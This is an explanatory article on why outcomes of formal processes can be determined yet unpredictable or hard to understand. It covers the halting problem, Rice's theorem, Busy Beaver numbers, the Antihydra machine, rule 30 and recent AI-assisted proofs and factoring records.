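# Limits on predicting formal processes that human reasoning cannot readily follow

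## What it means for an outcome to be determined, predictable, checkable or understood

A formal process is one in which stated rules and a stated starting point determine every step, and therefore the outcome. Examples include computer programs, proofs written for a machine to check, trained neural networks, and cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule. Often nobody can say in advance what the outcome will be, for a variety of reasons. For some questions about programs, no general method of solution exists. For other processes a method exists, but it takes as long as running the process, or it needs a starting measurement more exact than anyone can make. Some processes have too many steps for a person to follow, and some agents outthink whoever is trying to predict them. In everyday English, "unpredictable" covers all these cases, which makes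 the reasons easy to mix up.

The puzzle is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated a memoir by the engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, and added notes of her own. The last note in Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine* contains its best-known remark, that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace thought people could write the orders without knowing what would come out. She pointed out in an earlier note that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as someone knows which operations to carry out. She also saw a use for the engine in astronomy, where she expected it to remove arithmetical slips. Astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients for disturbances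 in the moon's motion, but their values agreed exactly for only 101 and differed even in sign for fourteen.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a variant of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, explaining that he calculated in a hurry, assumed that two voltages were equal, and forgot the assumption. This reply is weak on its own, since he would have been surprised less often if he had calculated more carefully. His stronger reply is that the objection rests on a false assumption, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out consequences takes effort, sometimes an enormous amount, and until someone has done it the result can surprise even the person who wrote the rules. Lovelace and Turing don't really disagree, because her remark was about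 where a machine's operations come from, not what people know of the results.

### Four properties that come apart

An outcome is *determined* when the rules and the starting point fix it, whether or not anyone knows what it is. It is *predictable* when somebody can make a correct statement about it, even an approximate or probabilistic one, before observing it. It is *checkable* when somebody can confirm or reject a proposed outcome with far less work than finding it would take. *Understood* is the hardest to define, but a workable test is whether a person can follow why the rules lead to this outcome well enough to work out how changing the starting point would affect it.

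The prime factors of a large number are determined and easy to check but hard to find. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two primes that the company RSA Security set as one of its factoring challenges. Only one pair of prime factors is possible, so the answer was fixed before anyone found it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors, which Weis found on 19 September 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the factors takes one multiplication. By the method taught at school, that means 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products and many additions, which a patient person could finish by hand. A partial check takes a minute. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 =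 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

People can also predict without understanding. Menabrea described how Gaspard de Prony organised people to compute large mathematical tables for the French government. One group prepared the formulas, another calculated values at intervals, and about eighty people filled in the values between by adding and subtracting, which was all the arithmetic most of them knew. The same approach works on the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each larger than the last by 2, so the next gap is 11 and the next square is 36. Someone who has never heard of multiplication can correctly extend this table as far as they like without knowing why the gaps grow by 2.

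A computer can check a proof that nobody yet understands. In late October 2026, Rousseau (2026), working with Isaac Rudich, proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* that a method with no random choices can factor every whole number $N$ in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $N$, however small. Claude produced the proof, about 35,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rousseau and Rudich specified and audited the 13-line statement of the theorem but did not read the proof. It relies on a counting method from disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles need exponentially growing time. Those disproofs were less than a day old, and they had no human-readable explanation either. On 21 November, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, posted a rough outline of the argument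 in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, so a claim that nobody understands a proof should include a date.

### Machines, automata, networks and a notation for cost

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) describes it as a tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head positioned over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step it reads the cell under the head, writes a symbol, moves the head left or right and may change state, according to a finite table. If it reaches a special halting state, it stops, and the tape holds the result. For example, a complete machine can have just two rules. In state A, if the cell holds a 1, the machine leaves it, moves right and stays in A; if the cell is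 blank, it writes a 1 and halts. Started at the left end of 111, this machine passes over the three 1s, writes another and stops, so it adds one to a number in tally marks.

Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, defines a machine's "complete configuration" at a given moment as its internal state, the symbols on its tape and the position of its head. In an automatic machine, the same complete configuration always leads to the same next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* contrasts automatic machines with Turing's choice machines, whose next state depends on an outside operator. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, a Turing machine can compute anything that any other reasonable, general model of computation can.

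The work in a computation usually grows with the size of the input, $n$, and O-notation describes how fast. A number of steps $f(n)$ is $O(g(n))$ if there are positive constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $|f(n)| \le c\,|g(n)|$ for every $n$ above $n_0$. The notation therefore ignores constant factors and small inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye's example is testing whether a word is a palindrome. A machine with one tape has to move its head back and forth between the two ends of the word, on trips that get shorter each time. This takes about $n^2/2$ moves for $n$ letters, which is $O(n^2)$. A machine with a second tape can copy the word and run through the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about $3n$ moves, or $O(n)$. For 1,000 letters, the first machine makes about 500,000 moves and the second about 3,000. The work grows much faster when factoring by trial division, which can take about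 $2^{n/2}$ divisions for a number $n$ bits long, so two more bits double the work.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. This is rule 30:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
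|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30, hence the name. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the first three updates give:

```
start   0 0 0 1 0 0 0
row 1   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
row 2   0 1 1 0 0 1 0
row 3   1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The middle cell of row 3, for instance, has 1, 0, 0 above it, so the table gives 1. These rows took 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 updates, and $n$ rows take $n^2 + 2n$, which is $O(n^2)$. A million rows therefore take about a trillion updates, each as easy to follow as those above.

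Some rules let people skip that work. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the pattern starts from a single 1, then after 1,024 steps the row holds exactly two 1s, each 1,024 cells from the starting cell, and the same holds for every power of two. Rule 30 appears to have no comparable shortcut, a property that Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls computational irreducibility. So a person can understand every step of rule 30 and still be unable to say what one cell in row one million holds. Someone given only a 0 or 1 for that cell would probably have to run the automaton again to check it.

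A neural network is a list of numbers, called weights, with a fixed recipe for applying them to an input. For example, a tiny network might receive the input (1, 2). One unit multiplies the inputs by 0.5 and 1, adds the products and subtracts 1, which gives 1.5. Another multiplies them by −1 and 0.25 and adds the products, which gives −0.5. The recipe replaces negative results with zero, so this unit outputs 0. The output unit then computes 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0 = 3. Large language models do the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The outcome is still determined if the random numbers count as part of the starting point.

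An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's results on examples. Turing saw why something like this might be necessary. He estimated that sixty workers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and he suggested building a "child" machine and educating it instead. Lovelace's phrase fits such a machine awkwardly, because its makers know how to order the training but may not know how to order, or even describe, what the trained network does.

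### By whom, how precisely, and for how many cases

A claim that something is unpredictable means little unless it is clear who is predicting and with what resources, how precise the prediction must be, and whether it is for one case or for all cases.

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. His challenge applied to an observer who saw only inputs and outputs. Anyone with the program's text and a second machine could have predicted each reply within two seconds by running the program.

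Resources matter as much as access, and they change. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250 over several months, using tens of thousands of computers, and one member expected the computing cost of RSA-260 to be roughly three times as high, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. The engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260 in September 2026, about two weeks after starting the main computation. It used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* explains that Lu had no new algorithm but had cut the practical cost of the most expensive stage about tenfold with better-optimised software on GPUs.

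How precise a prediction needs to be depends on its use. Turing considered the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities instead of digits. He granted that no digital computer could predict its exact answers. But if asked for π, a digital computer could pick 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell which machine was answering. A rough value of π is good enough for many purposes, but a factor of RSA-896 with one wrong digit is useless.

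People most often go wrong on whether a claim is about one case or all cases, in part because a single outcome can never be unpredictable in the mathematical sense. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any particular result is one that simply prints it. A program that prints the factors of RSA-896 was always possible, but until September nobody knew which program that was. Mathematical claims about unavoidable work therefore have to cover an infinite family of cases.

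Claims of that kind can have surprisingly little to do with any case of practical interest. In November 2026 Google released a paper by Cogentic, its system of AI agents, with a claimed proof of a better bound on the expected time for factoring any whole number. The proof still needed examining, and Google had not yet published the files of its Lean version, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). The record it would beat, by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance, dates from 1992. Leaving out smaller terms, both bounds have the form

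$$\exp\left(c\,(\ln N)^{a}\,(\ln\ln N)^{1-a}\right),$$

with $a = 1/2$ and $c = 1$ in 1992, and $a = 1/3$ and $c = 105$ in the new paper. The smaller $a$ wins eventually. Setting the two expressions equal shows that "eventually" means numbers of roughly 18 trillion digits. Meanwhile the number field sieve, the algorithm Lu used, already seemed to run with $a = 1/3$, but nobody had managed to prove it without relying on unproven assumptions. So a guarantee for every number can be useless for the number on someone's desk, and a method that handles that number well can come with no guarantee at all. The halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, has the same split: no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program, yet anyone can see that the tally-mark machine stops on 111.

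## Questions about programs that no general method can answer

Anyone who runs a program that eventually stops will see it stop if they wait long enough. But a program that is still running after a year may stop later or run forever. Determining whether a program will eventually stop is called the halting problem. It is *undecidable*, which means that no single algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case.

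### Why no algorithm solves the halting problem

The proof goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short modern version, which starts from the fact that a program is a finite piece of text. One can therefore list all programs in a fixed order, shortest first, and number them $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. Inputs are numbers too, so a program can receive its own number as input.

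Suppose there is a decider, $D$, that always finishes and, given any $i$ and $j$, outputs 1 if $T_i$ stops on input $j$ and 0 if $T_i$ runs forever. This assumption leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Use $D$ to write a new program, $N$. On input $i$, it runs $D$ to find out whether $T_i$ stops on input $i$. If $D$ outputs 1, $N$ enters an endless loop. If $D$ outputs 0, $N$ stops.
2. $N$ is a program, so it is somewhere in the list. Call its number $d$, so that $N$ is $T_d$.
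3. Run $N$ on input $d$. If it stops, then $T_d$ stops on $d$, so $D$ outputs 1, so $N$ loops forever.
4. If instead it runs forever, then $D$ outputs 0, so $N$ stops.

Both possibilities contradict themselves, so $D$ cannot exist. A table makes the trick easier to see. Suppose the first four programs behave like this on the first four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
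| $T_1$ | **stops** | runs | stops | stops |
| $T_2$ | runs | **runs** | stops | runs |
| $T_3$ | stops | stops | **stops** | runs |
| $T_4$ | runs | stops | runs | **runs** |
| $N$ | runs | stops | runs | stops |

$N$ reverses every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from $T_1$ on input 1, from $T_2$ on input 2, and so on through the whole list. Since the list contains every program, $N$ cannot be a program.

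The proof shows that every proposed decider fails on some program. There is no program on which every decider fails, because for any single program, either always outputting "stops" or always outputting "runs forever" is correct. As with the program that prints the factors of RSA-896, a correct method exists even if nobody knows which it is. One can also repair a decider by adding the program it got wrong as a special case, but the repaired decider is a different program, so the same construction produces a different $N$ on which it fails.

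Many programs are as easy to classify as the tally-mark machine. For example, a program with no loops or backward jumps clearly stops. Useful tools can handle many harder cases if they are allowed to give up on some. The theorem rules out only a method that always gives an answer and is always right.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Halting might look like an odd, isolated problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs do.

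No general method can tell whether a program adds one to its input, because such a method would solve the halting problem. For any program $T_i$ and input $j$, we can write a program $P$ that takes an input $n$, runs $T_i$ on $j$, discards the result, and then outputs $n + 1$. If $T_i$ stops on $j$, $P$ adds one to every number. If $T_i$ runs forever, $P$ never outputs anything. A method that could always tell whether a program adds one would therefore also reveal whether $T_i$ stops on $j$.

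The general proof replaces "adds one" with any property of a program's results. A program $L$ that never stops on any input either has the property or lacks it. Let $K$ be a program that differs from $L$ in this respect. We can then write a program that first runs $T_i$ on $j$ and then runs $K$ on its own input. This program has the same results as $K$ if $T_i$ stops on $j$, and the same results as $L$ if $T_i$ doesn't, so deciding whether the new program has the property again decides halting.

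No algorithm can correctly determine whether every program has a given property if that property meets two conditions. First, the property must depend only on what the program computes. In Bédard's formulation, if two programs give the same results on the same inputs, including running forever on the same inputs, then both have the property or neither does. Second, the property must be non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others don't. Examples include whether a program ever outputs 7, whether it ignores its input, and whether it always gives the same results as a particular reference program.

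The theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as how many lines it has or whether it contains the word "while", and an algorithm can answer both of these. It also doesn't apply to whether a program stops on input 5 within a thousand steps, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing. Running the program for a thousand steps answers that question. But some questions outside the theorem are still undecidable. Whether a Turing machine ever enters a particular internal state depends on how it works rather than what it computes, yet a general method for answering this would solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine halts by entering a halting state.

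Rice's theorem, like the halting result, is about a method that must handle every program. A programmer who chooses the program can avoid this limit by writing one whose behaviour is easy to prove. Anyone who argues from Rice's theorem to what people can verify about AI systems has to account for that difference.

### Real computers are finite

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory, and the halting problem is decidable for any machine with a fixed memory and no outside input. Such a machine can be in only finitely many states, and each state determines the next, so it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way to detect such a cycle, which is to store every configuration until one of them recurs.

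A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually halt or repeat a state, so running it long enough will show whether it halts. But this can take too long to be practical, even for a machine with only 300 bits of memory, which is less than 38 bytes. A machine with $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible states, so 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A computer that worked through $10^{18}$ states a second could need more than $10^{64}$ years to reach the first repeat. Many programs stop or fall into a cycle long before that, and for others somebody can find an argument that avoids the search.

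A program that would run forever on an ideal machine may stop on a real one only because it runs out of memory. Knowing that it stops there doesn't tell the programmer whether it would ever finish with unlimited memory. Useful proofs usually cover every memory size, and undecidability means that no algorithm can settle all such questions.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

The programs in the proofs above are artificial. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that tests whether hard cases are all large or contrived. In this game, every Turing machine with $n$ states that uses only the symbols 0 and 1 starts on a tape full of 0s. Some machines never stop. The Busy Beaver number, BB($n$), is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that does stop.

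This two-state machine takes as many steps as possible before it halts:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

Square brackets mark the cell under the head:

```
start   0   0  [0]  0    A
step 1  0   0   1  [0]   B
step 2  0   0  [1]  1    A
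step 3  0  [0]  1   1    B
step 4 [0]  1   1   1    A
step 5  1  [1]  1   1    B
step 6  1   1  [1]  1    halt
```

So BB(2) is at least 6, and it is exactly 6 because every other two-state machine either stops within six steps or never stops.

No algorithm can compute BB($n$) for every $n$. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an $n$-state machine still running after BB($n$) + 1 steps will never stop. This version of the problem is as hard as the original, because a machine can begin by writing any desired input on its tape. A computable upper bound on BB($n$) would also solve it, so BB($n$) must eventually exceed every computable sequence.

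Each value is still a whole number, and that argument doesn't rule out finding some of them. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Confident predictions about these values have a poor record. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

### How BB(5) was established

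In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily confirm this by running the machine. Showing that no five-state machine stops later required a proof that every machine still running after that many steps runs forever, which took another 35 years.

There are $21^{10}$, or about 16.7 trillion, ways to fill in the rules of a five-state machine. Blanchard and colleagues cut this to 181,385,789 by filling in rules only when a machine needs them. They start with an empty table and run the machine until it reaches a missing rule, then create one new machine for each way to fill the gap. If a machine runs forever without using some of its rules, one proof that it never halts covers every way of filling in those rules. They also count machines that differ only in the names of their states as one.

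They then passed each machine through a series of deciders. Unlike the impossible decider in Turing's proof, each of these may return "unknown". The first looks for machines that repeat themselves, either in place or while drifting along the tape. Most of the others look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting configuration, and in which a step from any member leads to another member. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts.

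The set can include configurations that the machine never reaches. Suppose a machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state E. A proof that it always reads a 1 in that state shows that it runs forever, even if nobody can predict where the head will be after a billion steps.

| Method | Found to halt | Found to run forever |
|---|---|---|
| Running briefly and detecting loops | 48,379,711 | 126,994,099 |
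| Closed sets built from short tape patterns | 0 | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets built from repeated blocks | 0 | 6,577 |
| Closed sets supplied in advance and checked | 0 | 40 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 0 | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 0 | 13 |
| **Total** | **48,379,894** | **133,005,895** |

Loop detection and short runs settled about 97% of the machines. The last 13 each needed an individual proof. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after about $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, which would take more than $10^{35}$ years at a billion steps a second. Contributors found the loop by working out rules that skip many steps at a time. Another machine, Skelet #17, needed almost 7,000 lines of formal proof.

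Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, began the work as a public project in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, completed a proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Coq itself generates the list of machines and runs the deciders, which mxdys proved correct, so no machine can have been missed by accident. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin of Busy Beaver research.

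### Six states

With one more state, even writing down the known lower bound takes special notation. Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. The next operation, written with two arrows, is repeated exponentiation: $10 \uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $10^{10^{10}}$, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Three arrows mean repeating the two-arrow operation. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than $2 \uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 5$ steps. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* unpacks this number from the inside out:

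$$2 \uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 5 = 2 \uparrow\uparrow (2 \uparrow\uparrow (2 \uparrow\uparrow (2 \uparrow\uparrow 2))).$$

The innermost bracket is 4, and $2 \uparrow\uparrow 4$ is 65,536. A tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, then gives the *height* of the final tower. Nobody could run this machine long enough to see it halt, but mxdys proved that it does, also in Coq, from rules that summarise huge numbers of steps.

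The list of six-state machines has about 33 billion entries. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 were still undecided in August 2026. By 30 October the number was 608, counting equivalent machines once, or 1,303 counting them separately, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. BusyBeaverWiki attributes September's jump in solved machines largely to the growing use of AI solvers.

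Some of these machines have turned out to halt. In February 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor called prurq found one that halts after 30,505,241,149,212 steps. Someone who had watched its first 30 trillion steps would have had no obvious reason to expect it to halt.

Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out what some of the machines do. Their system, based on the Gemini model, runs a machine and looks for recurring patterns on its tape. It then guesses arithmetic rules that summarise many steps, tests them on further runs, writes an informal proof and translates it into Lean. For eleven six-state machines with no earlier published analysis, it proved that each machine halts if and only if a short list of arithmetic rules leads to a certain kind of number or set of numbers.

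That is progress in understanding the machines, but the system did not determine whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call them Cryptids, using the word for any undecided machine with an exact, compact mathematical description. Other Busy Beaver researchers reserve it for machines whose mathematical problem they believe to be hard. It is too early to tell whether the eleven meet that stricter standard, because few people have tried to solve their problems. A problem with a compact description can still be hard to answer. In 1972 John Conway proved that for one family of equally simple arithmetic rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a given starting number ever leads to 1.

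### Machines that standard axioms cannot settle

Bédard shows that a mathematician working from a fixed set of axioms cannot prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does, even by treating each program separately. This holds provided that a computer can check the proofs and that the axioms prove nothing false. If such proofs always existed, one could take any program and alternate between running it a little further and searching a little further through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

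People have built specific machines of this kind, usually for ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory), whose axioms are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The machine works through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine runs forever. Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that if the machine has $k$ states, ZF can't prove the value of BB($k$) or of any later Busy Beaver number, so it can prove only finitely many of them.

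Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson's first machine, in May 2016, had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the smallest machine was 432 states in August 2025 and then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, the last three with help from ChatGPT or Claude. ZF can prove the value of BB(5), so the first Busy Beaver number whose value it cannot prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

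Undecidability is about a whole class of questions and any possible algorithm, while independence is about one statement and one set of axioms, and the statement may be provable from stronger axioms. The 215-state machine's future is as determined as any other machine's. Anyone who believes that ZF is consistent should believe that the machine never halts, although they can't prove this from ZF alone. Nobody has shown that any six-state machine is independent of ZF, and Dos Santos and colleagues call the idea speculative.

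Machines with far fewer than 215 states can also encode ordinary mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The machine therefore halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of BB(25) would require settling the conjecture.

### Antihydra

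The best-known undecided six-state machine is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. These are all its rules, with "1RB" meaning "write 1, move right, go to state B":

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the cell holds 0 | 1RB | 0LC | 1LD | 1LA | 1LF | halt |
| If the cell holds 1 | 1RA | 1LE | 1LC | 0LB | 1RE | 0RA |

A contributor called Racheline soon found that the machine is doing simple arithmetic with two numbers. In the notation used here, they start at $a = 8$ and $b = 0$. If $a$ is even, add 2 to $b$; if $a$ is odd, subtract 1 from $b$. Then add half of $a$, rounded down, to $a$. Halt if $b$ reaches −1. As a program, that is:

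```
a, b = 8, 0
while b != -1:
    if a % 2 == 0:
        b = b + 2
    else:
        b = b - 1
    a = a + a // 2
```

The numbers appear on the tape as rows of 1s. After 11 steps the machine has written four 1s, which represent $a = 8$ and $b = 0$. From then on, each time it completes a round, the tape holds $b$ 1s, a 0 and another $a - 4$ 1s. The first four rounds take 47, 111, 250 and 500 steps, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* works out, and lead to these values:

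| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

The machine halts if odd values of $a$ ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. After the first few rounds, the odd and even values show no obvious pattern, so it is natural to treat each round as a fair coin toss in which heads adds 2 to $b$ and tails subtracts 1. In this model, the chance that the machine halts is the chance that $b$ ever reaches −1.

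Let $q$ be the chance that $b$ ever falls one below its present value. Half the time this happens on the next toss. The other half of the time $b$ first rises by 2, and must then fall by 3 in total. It can fall only one at a time, so it has to make three separate one-step descents, each with chance $q$. Therefore

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (q - 1)(q^2 + q - 1) = 0.$$

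The possible solutions between 0 and 1 are $q = 1$ and $q = (\sqrt{5} - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. The first can't be right, because $b$ rises by half a point per toss on average, so it has some chance of drifting upwards and never coming back. That leaves 0.618. To get from $b$ down to −1 takes $b + 1$ descents, so the chance of ever halting is

$$P(b) = 0.618^{\,b+1}.$$

At the start, with $b = 0$, the chance of halting is 62%, so someone who knew only the coin model should have bet that Antihydra would halt. Three even numbers in a row then raised $b$ to 6 and cut the chance to 3.4%. By round 9, $b$ was 12 and the chance was about 0.2%.

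Since then people have run the rules for $2^{38}$ rounds, or about 275 billion, and by then $b$ was above $2^{37}$. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the remaining chance of halting is below about $10^{-28{,}723{,}042{,}565}$. The machine itself could never have run this far on real hardware, because its rows of 1s grow by half each round and would fill a tape of eight trillion cells after about 70 rounds. The arithmetic version stores $a$ in binary, which takes far less space, and fast multiplication can advance the leading digits by many rounds at once.

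Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* applies Conway's word "probviously", from "probabilistic" and "obvious", to the claim that Antihydra never halts. Hardly anyone who has seen the numbers would bet against the claim. But at the end of October 2026 BusyBeaverWiki still listed the problem as unsolved, and running the machine longer would settle it only if the machine halted.

The calculation isn't a proof, because Antihydra's starting values determine whether each $a$ is odd or even, and nobody has proved that the results keep behaving like fair coin tosses. The same reasoning fails for a program that starts at 1, repeatedly adds 2 and stops at the first even number. A coin model gives it a chance of less than one in a thousand of lasting ten rounds, but it runs forever. The pattern is obvious in this example, but subtler ones can escape notice. Blanchard and colleagues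 warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting for a machine that provably never halts.

Selection can mislead people too. The machine that holds the BB(5) record also follows simple arithmetic rules, which Brubaker sets out. It starts with $x = 0$ and halts when $x$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. Otherwise it replaces $x$ with $(5x + 18)/3$ if the remainder is 0, or $(5x + 22)/3$ if it is 1. If remainders came up at random, the chance of surviving the first 14 checks would be $(2/3)^{14}$, or about 0.3%. The machine survived them and halted at the fifteenth, with $x = 12{,}284$. This is much less surprising given that people picked it out of 181 million machines because it ran for so long. Selection hardly matters for Antihydra, because even a search through 33 billion machines can't make up for a chance with 28 billion zeros after the decimal point. The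 remaining doubt is about the coin model itself.

One way Antihydra could halt is through an unbroken run of odd values of $a$. When $a$ is odd, the next value is $(3a - 1)/2$, so $a - 1$ becomes $3(a - 1)/2$. If $a - 1$ is divisible by $2^k$, the next $k$ rounds are therefore all odd. If $a - 1$ is ever divisible by $2^{b+1}$, $b$ will fall to −1 in the next $b + 1$ rounds. After $2^{38}$ rounds, $a$ has about 160 billion binary digits and $b$ is about 137 billion, so some numbers of that size have this property. To prove that Antihydra never halts, somebody has to show that its sequence never reaches such a number and that $b$ never reaches −1 by a less direct route.

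Antihydra's rule is similar to the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number $x$ with $3x + 1$. Brubaker explains that nobody knows of an exact link between the two problems, although popular accounts sometimes say that Antihydra encodes the conjecture. Solving one wouldn't automatically solve the other, but a technique that worked on one would be promising for the other. Antihydra has only one starting number, rather than the infinitely many that the Collatz conjecture covers, but it is still hard because it apparently never stops, and no finite run can confirm this.

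According to BusyBeaverWiki, Antihydra is more closely related to Kurt Mahler's problem about the powers of 3/2. For a suitable constant $K$, $a - 1$ after $n$ rounds is the whole part of $K(3/2)^n$. Mathematicians know very little about how the fractional parts of such numbers are distributed, so they also know very little about how often the whole parts are odd or even. To prove that Antihydra never halts, it would be enough to show that odd values never make up more than two thirds of the total, which is a weaker claim than that odd and even values occur like fair coin flips. In the simulated run, odd values make up about half.

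## Processes that cannot be predicted faster than they run

Nobody knows whether Antihydra ever halts, but anyone can find its two numbers after a thousand rounds by simulating all thousand. Undecidability doesn't prevent this kind of prediction, because simulation always gives the answer eventually, but simulating many rounds can take a long time. For some processes there is a shortcut. A formula gives the position of an idealised planet at any date, so an astronomer can work out where it will be in a million years without calculating every orbit in between. For many other processes, nobody has found such a formula, and there may not be one.

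### Wolfram's conjecture

A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running it. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram presents irreducibility as a consequence of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. A scientist or computer predicting a process is also carrying out a computation. Wolfram argues that if this computation is no more sophisticated than the process itself, we can't expect the predictor to reach the outcome before the process does.

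The principle is a conjecture. The best evidence for it is that some very simple systems are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given a suitable starting state. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, is universal. Nobody has proved that rule 30 is, although Wolfram expects so.

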